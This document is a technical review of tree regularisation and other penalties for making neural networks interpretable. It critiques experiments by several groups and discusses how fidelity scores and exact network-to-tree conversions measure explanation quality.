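The path length of a global tree isn't directly comparable with that of a regional one. For example, a network might output "yes" above $y = 0.4$ in the left half of the data and above $y = 0.6$ in the right half. A global tree has to test $x$ and then $y$, so its path length is 2. Within either half, one test on $y$ is enough, so the regional path length is 1. Wu and colleagues therefore say that a global path length often overstates the complexity within a region. To compare all the networks on the same scale, they fit regional trees to every network, including those trained with L2 or the global penalty, and plot the regional path lengths.

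Some conversion like this is necessary, but this one favours the regional method, since only the regional penalty trains networks to have short regional trees. This is the same bias as in the earlier comparison with L1 and L2, but now between two kinds of tree regularisation. The regional measure also does not count the effort of finding the right region. That is reasonable if the region is a hospital unit, because the doctor knows which unit the patient is in, but less so if the reader has to work the region out. Publishing both path lengths for each network would let readers choose the one that fits their situation.

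Wu and colleagues also describe the measure inconsistently. The text defines it as the longest regional path length, but the captions describe an average over the regions. If they plotted the average, the measure suits the sum penalty best, because the average is the sum divided by the number of regions. In that case, any lead SparseMax has over the sum penalty is more impressive.

### The five-rectangle test

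Wu and colleagues first tried the method on synthetic data with two features. Five rectangles, each 1 wide and 0.5 high, lie side by side along the $x$ axis and define the two classes. The first three are centred at $y = 0.4$ and the last two at $y = 0.6$. Each rectangle's range of $x$ values is one region. The training set has only 250 points, with 5% of the labels flipped, while the test set is dense and free of noise.

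| Penalty | Strength | Test accuracy | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.830 | 17.9 |
| L2 | 0.001 | 0.855 | 16.1 |
| Global tree | 1 | 0.845 | 6.3 |
| Regional, sum | 0.1 | 0.917 | 10.1 |
| Regional, SparseMax | 0.1 | 0.931 | 8.2 |

SparseMax beats the sum on both measures. It is also nearly eight percentage points more accurate than L2, with about half the path length. But the global tree penalty gives the shortest trees in the table, even under regional scoring. SparseMax is 8.5 points more accurate than the global penalty but needs 1.9 more tests. The extra accuracy may well justify the less simple explanation. The table has only one network per penalty, each trained at a single strength, so it can't show how the trade-off curves compare. However, Wu and colleagues report that a slightly stronger L2 penalty made the network give nearly every input the same answer,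 and that the global penalty soon reduced the boundary to a single straight line.

The regional networks also had information that the others lacked. Their penalty contains the positions of the region boundaries, and the true rule changes at one of these, $x = 3$. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and regard using such information as the purpose of the method, since experts often have it. A network trained with L2 and given the region as an extra input would still have been a useful comparison.

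The experiment is an odd choice for showing that one tree is not enough, because a single tree can describe the true rule with at most three tests, one to find the side of $x = 3$ and two on $y$. Within a region, two tests are enough. The best network in the table has a path length of 8.2, about four times what the rule requires. In a footnote, Wu and colleagues accept that carefully tuning the global penalty might recover the true structure, though they think this would be hard to do consistently.

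### Four public datasets

Wu and colleagues then used four datasets from the UC Irvine repository, a public collection for machine learning research:

- **Bank:** 45,211 people contacted in a marketing campaign, with 17 features. The task is to predict who subscribed.
- **Gamma:** 19,020 simulated telescope images, with 11 features. The task is to separate gamma particles from background.
- **Adult:** 48,842 people, with 14 features. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.
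- **Wine:** 4,898 Portuguese wines, with 11 features. The task is to predict which have a quality score of at least 5.

They trained six-layer networks at 20 strengths of each penalty, with three runs at each strength. The plots use the F1 score instead of AUC. F1 combines the share of "yes" predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the network finds, and it is 0 if the network finds none.

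The regional networks had the highest scores at short path lengths. Wu and colleagues report that regional tree regularisation outperformed global tree regularisation at path lengths of 3 to 6 on Bank, 4 to 7 on Gamma, 5 to 8 on Adult and 3 to 4 on Wine. On Gamma, Adult and Wine, L2 produced few networks with path lengths below about 5, because F1 fell to 0 soon after the penalty began to have an effect. The global tree penalty often failed in the same way.

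The 2021 version adds a penalty on the total number of nodes in a global tree. This penalty did worse than one on path length. As its strength increased, networks jumped from long trees with high F1 to short trees with low F1, with little in between. Wu and colleagues suggest that node count varies more than path length, which makes it harder to estimate. This supports their choice to train on path length, but doesn't necessarily make path length the better measure of what people find simple.

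All the classifiers compared on Bank are poor. The vertical axis runs only from 0.04 to 0.20, and if one person in ten subscribes, answering "yes" for everybody gives an F1 of 0.18. Wu and colleagues also trained every network for the full 500 epochs, without stopping early, to preserve the effects of overfitting. The unregularised networks overfitted and scored badly as a result, so a penalty can more easily appear not to reduce accuracy.

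Another weakness is that the method is meant to use regions that people understand, but for these datasets the regions came from k-means clustering, which groups the data around five centres and assigns each input to the nearest one. Wu and colleagues say they wanted a generic method to show how widely the approach applies. But to find a bank customer's region by hand, a reader would have to compare 17 features with five centres, which is 85 comparisons before the first test of the tree. The path lengths of 3 to 6 don't include these comparisons. The experiments show that the optimisation works, but they give little evidence about whether the explanations are simple.

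### Intensive care and HIV

The clinical experiments have more sensible regions. For intensive care, the networks predict treatments, including ventilation, sedation and drugs to raise blood pressure, and doctors suggested two ways to divide patients. One uses the SOFA score, a standard summary of organ failure, and puts patients more than one standard deviation below or above the mean in separate groups. The other uses the five care units, such as trauma or cardiac surgery. For HIV, the regions are four ranges of the CD4 count at the start of treatment: below 200, 200 to 300, 300 to 500, and above 500 cells per cubic millimetre.

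Wu and colleagues report that the regional penalty gave the best networks at low complexity for every outcome they plot. On several intensive-care outcomes, the globally penalised networks stayed close to the unregularised ones, and on two others they had low accuracy and long trees. In the earlier experiments the global penalty shortened the trees for sepsis patients, so its failure here may be due as much to the penalty strengths tried as to the penalty itself. The HIV results are less convincing. For the onset of AIDS, the AUC axis runs from 0.55 to 0.59, so no penalty does much better than chance. For the other three outcomes shown, path lengths start at 10 or more, which is a lot to work through by hand.

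The fidelity scores of the regional trees are 0.876 for Wine, 0.881 for Gamma, 0.892 for Bank, 0.897 for HIV, 0.900 for intensive care and 0.910 for Adult. None reaches 0.95, the level that Wu and colleagues say a single small tree may be unable to reach when they motivate the method. The five HIV scores they published for single trees also average 0.897, so there is no sign that dividing the patients made the trees more faithful, although the comparison isn't controlled because the networks and the set of outcomes may differ. Wu and colleagues don't report fidelity for the competing penalties.

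Each leaf of the printed trees lists how many inputs of each class it holds. Assuming these are the network's predicted classes, the counts show how often each tree agrees with the network. The ventilation tree for patients with high SOFA scores has one test, on the patient's level of consciousness, and matches the network on all 11,903 inputs. The tree for low SOFA scores applies up to three tests of oxygen levels, 1.7 on average, and agrees with the network on 93% of inputs, compared with 86% for always answering "no". All of the disagreement is on the 1,857 inputs that need the third test, and the tree gets about a third of those wrong.

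The printed HIV trees are much weaker. Wu and colleagues show three trees for mortality, for patients with high, middling and low immunity. The middle tree has nine tests and ten leaves, but the same class has the majority in every leaf. As a yes-or-no explanation, it always gives the same answer, and pruning should have removed all its tests. Its leaves differ only in how common the other class is. In the high-immunity tree, one leaf out of nine has a different majority, so the tree agrees with the network on 83.3% of inputs, against 82.2% for a constant answer. That tree applies 3.1 tests to an average input, although the mortality plot shows path lengths of 10 to 22. The middle and high-immunity trees also both start with exactly 71,289 inputs, which is very unlikely for two separate groups of patients, so the drawings may contain errors.

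The evidence for clinical usefulness comes from the reactions of individual doctors. Wu and colleagues showed an intensive-care specialist nine trees, described as one for each outcome and SOFA region, which would cover three outcomes. He liked the regions because they matched his own categories of patient. He confirmed that level of consciousness should matter for ventilation, and he suggested new regions based on ventilation status after noticing that the sedation and ventilation trees were alike. An HIV specialist observed that the mortality trees include more drugs when immunity is lower, as he would expect for sicker patients. The printed trees do test for past treatment with one, two and three drugs as immunity falls, but in the middle tree those tests never change the prediction. Neither doctor compared these trees with ones from an L2 or globally penalised network, and Wu and colleagues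 didn't measure how well either doctor could predict the network's output, which controlled reader studies do.

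## An independent test with a sparse and orthogonal penalty

The experiments described so far all come from the group that invented tree regularisation. Schaaf and colleagues ran their own comparison on eight datasets and, unlike Wu and colleagues, also reported fidelity for the competing penalties. They weren't neutral either, since they were proposing their own penalty. Their penalty is a function of the weights that gradient descent can use directly, so it needs no path-length estimator.

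### Sparse weights at right angles

The L1-orthogonal penalty adds two terms, each with its own strength:

$$\Omega(W) = \lambda_1 \sum_{l} \lVert W_l \rVert_1 + \lambda_{\text{orth}} \sum_{l} \lVert W_l^{\top} W_l - I \rVert_1$$

$W_l$ is the matrix of weights leading into layer $l$, with one column for each unit in that layer. $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a matrix's entries, so the first term is the ordinary L1 penalty. $W_l^{\top} W_l$ contains the inner product of every pair of columns, and $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The second term is therefore zero when every column has length 1 and the columns are orthogonal to each other.

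A first-layer column with a single non-zero weight gives a boundary parallel to an axis, which a tree can copy with one test. But L1 alone might leave many units reading the same feature, so that their boundaries run parallel and the network predicts poorly. Schaaf and colleagues added the orthogonal term to spread the units over different features. Two units with two inputs show what each term does:

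| Weights of the two units | L1 term | Orthogonal term |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) | 2.83 | 0 |

L1 gives the first two rows the same penalty, and the orthogonal term gives the first and third the same penalty. Only the combination favours two boundaries that are each parallel to an axis and different from each other.

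This reasoning is strongest for the first layer. In later layers, a sparse column takes input from a few units in the layer below, but those units may already combine several features. The penalty therefore makes tree-like boundaries more likely but does not guarantee them.

### Eight datasets and one selection rule

Schaaf and colleagues used the parabola dataset from the original experiments and seven public datasets, ranging in size from Iris (150 flowers) to Diabetes (100,000 hospital records). For each penalty, they trained networks at many strengths and plotted the trade-off between AUC and average path length. None of the weight penalties trains a network on path length, so comparing them with each other avoids the bias that favoured tree regularisation in the earlier plots.

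On the seven public datasets, they report that the L1-orthogonal penalty consistently did best. Its advantage over L1 and standalone decision trees was small on Iris and Breast Cancer but much larger on Pima (diabetes among Pima Indians), Titanic (who survived the sinking) and Mushroom. The orthogonal term alone did not significantly shorten the trees on any of the seven.

The combined penalty had a built-in advantage over L1. With $\lambda_{\text{orth}}$ close to zero, it almost becomes L1, so a thorough search should find combined networks at least as good as the L1 ones. Searching over two penalty strengths also gives more chances of finding a short tree by luck.

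To compare fidelity, they first chose the setting for each penalty that gave the smallest path length while the network still matched the AUC of an unregularised network. This rule is sensible because it excludes settings that produce a trivial tree by making the network useless. They then kept the chosen strengths fixed and repeated training on five random splits of the data. However, the fidelity results don't include the path lengths of the chosen trees, so a reader can't tell whether a more faithful tree was also longer.

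Path lengths from different datasets aren't comparable here, because the minimum leaf size ranged from 5 examples on Iris to 250 on Diabetes. On Titanic, with about 535 training passengers and at least 35 in each leaf, a tree can have at most 15 leaves, compared with 240 on Diabetes.

The Titanic limit also makes the reported lengths doubtful. A balanced tree with 15 leaves applies about four tests to an average input. Some of the reported Titanic trees average 7.9 or 8.0 tests, which is possible only if almost every test splits off a single leaf of the minimum size. As with the original experiments, the order of the penalties within a dataset is more reliable than the number of steps.

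### Differences in fidelity and their spread

The table gives the mean fidelity over the five splits, with the standard deviation. A dash means that Schaaf and colleagues give no figure.

| Dataset | L1-orthogonal | L1 | Tree | Unregularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 0.95 ± 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.01 | 0.96 ± 0.01 |
| Iris | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.96 ± 0.01 |
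| Breast Cancer | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.93 ± 0.02 |
| Pima | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 0.87 ± 0.03 | – | 0.86 ± 0.03 |
| Titanic | 0.94 ± 0.02 | 0.93 ± 0.01 | – | 0.89 ± 0.02 |
| Mushroom | 0.98 ± 0.00 | 0.98 ± 0.00 | – | 0.98 ± 0.00 |
| Adult | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | – | 0.94 ± 0.00 |
| Diabetes | 0.92 ± 0.01 | – | – | 0.81 ± 0.01 |

The gains over no penalty are clear on Titanic and Diabetes, at 5 and 11 percentage points with standard deviations of 1 or 2. The evidence that the combined penalty is more faithful than L1 is much weaker. Its largest lead is on Pima, 0.90 against 0.87. That is a difference of about five patients in a test set of 154, and it is no larger than the standard deviation of the L1 result. Its leads on Breast Cancer and Titanic are also within the larger of the two standard deviations. It has no lead on Iris, Mushroom or Adult, and L1 is ahead on the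 parabola.

A lead this small could still be real. A lead for the combined penalty on each of the five splits, for example, would be better evidence than the averages alone, but the paper does not report results by split.

The choice of norm in the formula made more difference than the choice between L1 and L1-orthogonal. Schaaf and colleagues also tried the Frobenius norm, which combines squared entries instead of adding absolute values as the formula above does. The Frobenius version reached 0.97 on Diabetes, against 0.92 for the standard version, but fell to 0.88 on Pima.

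Tree regularisation's fidelity scores are within two points of the L1-orthogonal penalty's on all three datasets that have scores for both. The choice between them therefore depends on accuracy, tree length and the computation each requires.

### Where tree regularisation won, and where it failed

On the parabola, tree regularisation was the only method that gave high accuracy with short trees. The orthogonal and L1-orthogonal penalties shortened the trees but lost accuracy, and L1 never produced both a small tree and good predictions. This confirms the original result under somewhat different conditions, since Schaaf and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs and Wu and colleagues for 250.

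They attribute their penalty's poor performance to the data, since two features leave few combinations for it to exploit. The network's size may also matter, because its first layer had 100 units but no more than two directions in a plane can be at right angles to each other. Once two units of length 1 occupy those directions, a third unit that copies one of them adds 2 to the orthogonal term, while a unit with all its weights at zero adds 1. A strong penalty thus favours setting all the weights of most units to zero. On Iris, where the L1-orthogonal penalty matched tree regularisation, the layer had only 8 units for 4 features.

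On five of the eight datasets, tree regularisation gave no usable results because raising the penalty strength did not reliably shorten the trees. Schaaf and colleagues suspect that the cause is the large number of adjustable parameters in the network and its estimator. They used the same estimator design, with 25 hidden units, for every dataset, so more tuning might have made some of these runs usable. Still, the inventors of tree regularisation also had trouble with the global penalty on Adult, one of the five datasets.

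The two groups also seem to disagree about cost. Wu and colleagues put it at less than twice that of L2 per epoch, although their own sepsis figures come to about 2.5 times. Schaaf and colleagues report run times 30 to 70 times those of their penalty. Dividing their totals by the number of epochs helps to explain the gap:

| Dataset | Epochs | L1-orthogonal, total | Tree, total | Ratio | Extra time per epoch |
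|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabola | 1,000 | 42.7 s | 2,841.6 s | 67 | 2.8 s |
| Iris | 50 | 0.59 s | 17.8 s | 30 | 0.3 s |
| Breast Cancer | 10 | 6.4 s | 471.5 s | 73 | 46.5 s |

In the speech experiment, tree regularisation added 1,861 seconds to an epoch, 40 times the largest figure in the last column. But an epoch with L2 already took 2,116 seconds, so the total time less than doubled. An epoch on Iris takes about a hundredth of a second without the estimator, so adding a third of a second multiplies the time by 30.

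The ratio also depends on how often the estimator is refitted. In the regional experiments, fitting one global estimator took about 21 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for an epoch with L2. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019), another version of the regional paper, reports another 5.9 seconds for collecting the estimator's training examples. Refitting after every epoch would make training about 12 times slower than L2, while refitting every 25 epochs would make it about 1.5 times slower, ignoring the smaller amount of time needed to run the estimator at each step. Schaaf and colleagues don't state their refitting schedule.

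Both claims can therefore be true. The estimator may roughly double the training time of a large recurrent network, but it accounts for nearly all the training time of a small network on tabular data. Trying 20 penalty strengths on Breast Cancer would take about two minutes with the L1-orthogonal penalty and more than two and a half hours with tree regularisation.

### Shorter trees that change between runs

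Schaaf and colleagues also tested whether retraining gives the same explanation. They trained ten networks from different random weights at fixed penalty strengths and extracted a tree from each. Consistency is the share of test examples that all ten trees assign to the same class. The table shows three settings of the L1-orthogonal penalty for each dataset, from the shortest trees to the longest.

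| Dataset | Average path length | Fidelity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 2.4 / 4.7 / 7.9 | 0.98 / 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Mushroom | 1.4 / 6.4 / 14 | 1.00 / 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.90 / 0.93 / 1.00 |
| Adult | 1.7 / 16 / 39 | 1.00 / 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.82 / 0.88 / 0.92 |
| Diabetes | 3.9 / 16 / 57 | 1.00 / 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.84 / 0.59 / 0.87 |

Fidelity rises on every dataset as the trees shrink, and it rounds to 1.00 for trees with one or two tests on Mushroom and Adult. This is partly because a nearly trivial network is easy to copy. The table doesn't report accuracy, so it doesn't show how much of it the networks lost.

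Consistency, by contrast, tends to fall as the trees get shorter. In all four datasets the shortest trees agree with each other less than the longest ones do, although on Diabetes agreement is lowest at intermediate lengths. A Titanic tree with 2.4 tests matches its own network on 98% of passengers, yet the ten trees are not unanimous for 30% of passengers. Schaaf and colleagues offer two reasons. Decision trees are unstable, because a different test near the root changes everything below it. Networks that start from different weights also end up different, which seems to happen more under a strong L1-orthogonal penalty.

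The measure is strict because a single odd tree can lower it. A score of 0.70 could mean that nine trees are identical and the tenth differs on 30% of passengers, or that each of the ten differs from the others on a separate 3% of passengers. Some of the high scores are hard to believe. The longest Titanic trees differed from their own networks on 9% of passengers, yet all ten made the same prediction for each of the roughly 178 test passengers. The Frobenius version's results are less regular, with perfect consistency for its shortest Titanic trees and 0.53 for its shortest Mushroom trees.

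The mushroom tree with a single test, on odour, came from a network with an AUC of 0.88. Schaaf and colleagues judged this tree too short to be informative. They preferred the longer tree because it shows which combinations of features lead to a prediction and which features matter most, as these appear near the root.

Their complaint may apply to the network rather than the tree. If the network's predictions depend only on odour, the one-test tree describes them completely, and a longer tree would add nothing true. In that case, people can learn little about mushrooms from the network itself. If the network uses other features, the short tree leaves them out, and its fidelity should be lower as a result. Schaaf and colleagues conclude that complexity and comprehensibility are different things and call for user studies.

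### Penalties proposed since

Several later proposals also avoid building trees during training. Burkart and Huber trained a rule-based model alongside the network and penalised the network according to how explainable the rules were. They report competitive accuracy on four datasets. Huber also worked on the L1-orthogonal penalty. In a follow-up, Burkart and Faller replaced this approach with a differentiable penalty, computed on each training batch, that avoids repeatedly rebuilding the explanation. They report high fidelity and better accuracy than some of the baselines.

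*Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that needs no separate explanation because its weights directly form a set of decision rules. Each weight has a mask that can set it to exactly zero, whereas L1 often leaves weights only close to zero. The penalty measures the complexity of the resulting rule set.

The most recent proposal is close in spirit to the L1-orthogonal penalty. Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, trains a soft decision tree, in which every test is a weighted sum of all the features and sends each input down both branches with different probabilities. Let $\rho_j$ be feature $j$'s share of the total absolute weight in a test. The effective number of features is then

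$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j \rho_j^2}$$

Two features with equal shares give 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.22. Yang's penalty pushes each test towards a single dominant feature. Unlike L1, it depends only on the shares, so shrinking all the weights by the same factor doesn't reduce it.

Yang compared the penalties over five random seeds on Wine (178 wines, 13 features) and Digits (1,797 small images, 64 pixels):

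| Penalty | Wine: effective features | Wine: accuracy | Digits: effective features | Digits: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.94 | 100.0% | 45.28 | 92.3% |
| L1 | 5.23 | 100.0% | 30.13 | 94.9% |
| L2 | 8.49 | 100.0% | 43.25 | 96.0% |
| Concentration | 1.54 | 93.9% | 9.06 | 94.6% |

The drop in features is large, and accuracy on Digits is almost the same as with L1. On Wine, accuracy is 6 percentage points lower, or about two of the 36 test wines in each run. But the effective number of features in a test is a direct function of the quantity that the penalty trains on, so this comparison has the same bias as the original plots for tree regularisation.

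Yang also used a single strength for each penalty on each dataset. The concentration penalty's strength was 5 on Wine and 0.1 on Digits, while L1's was 0.1 on both. Since L1 still had perfect accuracy on Wine, a stronger L1 penalty might have removed more features without reducing accuracy.

A low feature count also doesn't make a soft tree easy to follow by hand. Each prediction combines all the leaves, so reproducing one on Digits means evaluating all 63 tests. Someone could replace each test with a hard yes-or-no question about its dominant feature, but Yang leaves the fidelity of these simplified rules to future work.

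### A second test, on a power grid

No one appears to have repeated the full eight-dataset comparison. The closest thing to a replication comes from electrical engineering. In *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained GRU networks to predict whether a simulated regional power grid in China stays stable after a fault. They tested L1, L2 and tree regularisation at six strengths, each ten times the last, and added their own version of tree regularisation.

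They also measured how accurate the explanation trees were on the true labels, which the original experiments left out. For each penalty, this table gives the strength with the most accurate tree:

| Penalty | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.899 | 0.759 | 0.807 |
| L2 | 0.878 | 0.901 | 0.957 |
| Tree | 0.931 | 0.890 | 0.939 |
| Wang and colleagues' version | 0.943 | 0.926 | 0.971 |

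Standard tree regularisation produced a network 5.3 percentage points more accurate than L2's, but its tree was slightly less accurate and less faithful. An engineer who planned to use only the tree would have gained nothing by choosing tree regularisation over L2. The search tried strengths tenfold apart, so it may also have missed better L2 networks. More importantly, Wang and colleagues don't report the size of these trees, so their results can't show which penalty gives the simplest explanation.

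Wang and colleagues' own version did best on all three measures. It gives the tree extra features taken from the physics of power grids, such as the sine of a generator's angle, and it trains the path-length estimator differently. Wang and colleagues argue that earlier estimators overfit because they have too few training examples. Creating more examples by adding random noise to the network's weights reduced the estimator's average error from 1.12 tests to 0.72. At a weak penalty strength, adding these examples and giving less weight to early ones raised fidelity from 0.810 to 0.829, and the physics features raised it to 0.847. The network's accuracy hardly changed.

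The criticism is only partly fair to the original method. Wu and colleagues had already added examples and discarded old ones, and they kept the estimator small because larger ones overfitted. For the power grid, the estimator had 126,452 inputs and a first layer of 1,000 units, so it had more than 126 million weights to fit from as few as 20 examples. Still, both groups found that tree regularisation depends on an estimator that is hard to train, which is consistent with the failures on five of Schaaf and colleagues' datasets.

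At the highest strength, standard tree regularisation reached a fidelity of 0.993, the best score in the comparison, but the network being explained was right on only 37.7% of cases, which is worse than tossing a coin.

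## What a fidelity score leaves out

Suppose a network predicts "yes" for 80 of 1,000 test cases and "no" for the rest. A decision tree that always predicts "no" without testing any features has a fidelity of 0.92 and a path length of 0. Its fidelity is higher than the best overall fidelity Wu and colleagues reported for regional trees on any of their datasets (0.910), yet it explains none of the network's 80 "yes" predictions.

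Calculating fidelity separately for each of the network's answers exposes the problem. The tree matches the network on 100% of the "no" cases and 0% of the "yes" cases. Cohen's kappa condenses this into one number, which measures how far agreement exceeds the level expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the fidelity, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the tree and the network gave each answer as often as they do now, but independently of each other. In the example, $p_e = 0.92 \times 1 + 0.08 \times 0 = 0.92$, so kappa is 0, on a scale where perfect agreement is 1.

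Now take a second tree that finds 70 of the 80 positives but also predicts "yes" for 90 of the other 920 cases.

| Tree | Fidelity | Fidelity on "yes" | Fidelity on "no" | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0.92 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Second tree | 0.90 | 87.5% | 90.2% | 0.53 |

Ranking by fidelity alone puts the useless tree first. Kappa puts the trees in the right order, but it depends on how common each answer is. The second tree's kappa would rise to 0.78 if the network predicted "yes" for half the cases and the tree kept the same per-class fidelities. Kappas from different tasks are therefore hard to compare, and the per-class figures are easier to interpret.

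*ReasonX* (2026) gives a finer breakdown by reporting the fidelity of each leaf in trees that stand in for a black-box model. If the second tree has a single "yes" leaf, 160 cases reach it and the network predicts "yes" for only 70 of them, so fidelity at that leaf is 44%. Someone whose case reaches that leaf would want to know this.

Copies that give only one answer also occur in practice. *GraphIP-Bench* (2026) measures how well an attacker can copy a graph neural network, which makes predictions about linked items. One attack, run with three random seeds, produced copies that predicted a single class at four query budgets. Their mean fidelity stayed at 28.4% as the number of queries rose from 1,375 to 13,752. In a rerun with ten seeds, three to six of the copies at each budget predicted a single class.

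A constant answer is also a useful baseline for the clinical trees from regional tree regularisation. The ventilation tree for patients with low SOFA scores removed half of the constant answer's disagreement with the network, while the HIV mortality tree for patients with high immunity removed only about 6%. The ten-point difference between their raw fidelities gives little indication of this gap.

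### A close copy that misses the network's advantage

An explanation can follow a network closely across the whole range of its outputs and still miss the reason for using it. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Fidelity Isn't Accuracy*, studied this in networks that predict a number instead of a class. A revision from February 2026 has the title *Faithful to What?*

The explanation here is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Eshbaugh fits it to the network's outputs and defines a linearity score:

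$$\text{linearity score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - g(x))^2\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(f(x))}$$

where $f$ is the network and $g$ is the linear copy. The score is the share of the variance in the network's outputs that the copy reproduces, a quantity usually called $R^2$. A score of 1 means a perfect copy, and 0 means the copy is no better than always predicting the network's average output. (Eshbaugh writes the score as λ(f), but it has nothing to do with penalty strength.)

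The 2025 version covers one synthetic curve, $y = x \sin(x)$ with added noise, and three public datasets. The first three columns of results show how much of the variance in the true values each model explains.

| Dataset | Linear regression | Network | Linear copy of the network | Linearity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic curve | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Medical insurance costs | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
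| Concrete strength | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| California house prices | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.70 |

On the insurance data, the copy reproduces 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but predicts actual costs no better than ordinary linear regression. The network's entire advantage lies in the 8% that the copy misses. (The text of the 2025 version gives the copy's own $R^2$ on costs as 0.67, but that is the linearity score for concrete, and both of the paper's tables give 0.78.)

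Eshbaugh stresses that the copies did slightly worse than linear models trained directly on the data. The largest gap is 0.012, and a gap like this is expected. Linear regression finds the linear model with the smallest squared error on its training data, so a linear copy of a network cannot do better there or keep the network's advantage, however well it copies the network.

A fidelity score of 0.92 correctly describes how well the copy matches the network, and someone who wants to know roughly what the network will predict for a new customer can use the copy. The copy fails only to explain why the network beats linear regression. That question is separate from fidelity, much as Zhou treated the fidelity of extracted rules as separate from their accuracy.

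The second question needs a separate test, such as measuring fidelity only on cases where the network and a simple baseline disagree. Suppose a network and logistic regression give the same answer on 90% of cases. A tree that matched the network on all of those but on only 20% of the rest would still have an overall fidelity of 0.92. None of the comparisons of regularisation schemes described so far reports fidelity on the cases where the two models disagree, although the argument for training a network at all depends on those cases.

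Higher fidelity can come with lower accuracy. *RECAST* (2026) presents a method for reconstructing a model from a small number of queries and tests it on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. With 100 queries, the reconstruction matched the original model on 75.6% of cases and was correct on 55.8%. A simpler baseline matched the original on 70.0% and was correct on 59.8%. The original model was correct on only 67.0%, so a closer copy also reproduces more of its mistakes.

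### Turning a network into an exact tree

At the other extreme, some trees match a network perfectly. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward network of ReLU units has a tree that gives exactly the same output for every input. A ReLU unit is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its weighted sum. The network reduces to a linear formula once the state of every unit is known, so a tree can test each unit's state in turn and store the formula at the leaf.

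Take a network with inputs $x$ and $y$, two units in the first layer and one in the second:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x - y), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x + y - 1), \qquad k = \text{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$$

The network predicts "yes" when $k$ is above zero. The tree first tests whether $x > y$. If not, $h_1$ is zero, so $k$ is zero and the answer is "no". If $x > y$, the tree tests whether $x + y > 1$. If not, $k$ equals $x - y$, which is positive, so the answer is "yes". If both tests pass, both units are on and $h_1 - h_2 = (x - y) - (x + y - 1) = 1 - 2y$, so the last test is whether $y < 0.5$. These three tests reproduce the network exactly, but the first two each combine two features, unlike the tests in an ordinary explanation tree.

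Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, automate this with an algorithm called RENTT. It works through the network layer by layer:

1. The first layer's weights supply the first tests.
2. RENTT runs every example in a dataset through the network and records which units are on.
3. For each pattern of on and off units that occurs, it rewrites the next layer's tests in terms of the original features.
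4. It adds nodes to the tree for those patterns only, then moves to the next layer.
5. Each leaf stores a linear formula. Any final function, such as one that converts scores to probabilities, comes afterwards.

The third step is a matrix product:

$$D_i = W_i A_i D_{i-1}, \qquad D_0 = W_0$$

$W_i$ contains the weights leading out of layer $i$, and $W_0$ contains the first layer's weights. $A_i$ has a 1 on its diagonal for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. $D_i$ contains the resulting weights on the original features.

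The fourth step is essential because the number of possible patterns doubles with every unit. Twelve hidden units allow 4,096 patterns, and 96 allow about $8 \times 10^{28}$. Monke and colleagues report these tree sizes:

| Dataset | Features | Hidden units | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of one number | 1 | 12 | 39 |
| Weighted sum of three numbers | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| Wine | 13 | 12 | 68 |
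| Iris | 4 | 12 | 114 |
| California housing | 8 | 12 | 159 |
| Diabetes, classification | 8 | 12 | 169 |
| Diabetes, regression | 10 | 12 | 201 |
| Car evaluation | 6 | 12 | 398 |
| Forest cover type | 54 | 96 | 7,638,684 |

The tree for the forest dataset has about 13 nodes for each of the dataset's 581,012 examples. Following a single route through it is no easier than running the network. A full route has 96 tests on up to 54 features each. Together with the formulas at the leaf, these tests take about 5,600 multiplications, compared with about 5,700 for the network.

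The small trees show that the size of an exact tree isn't a good measure of simplicity either. The network for the weighted sum learned its function almost perfectly. One formula with no tests would describe that function, but the network's tree has 48 nodes. This is probably because RENTT, as an exact conversion, includes tests even for units that are in the same state for nearly all the data. A fitted tree can leave those tests out.

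RENTT takes much less computation than an earlier exact method. According to the fitted trends, doubling the number of hidden units multiplies RENTT's running time by 2.5 to 2.8 and its memory use by 3.2 to 3.7, while the older method's running time grows about 500,000-fold. Monke and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that RENTT would need 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory for 10,000 hidden units. But these trends come from datasets with at most 1,728 examples. Each example has one pattern, so a small dataset keeps the tree small no matter how many units the network has.

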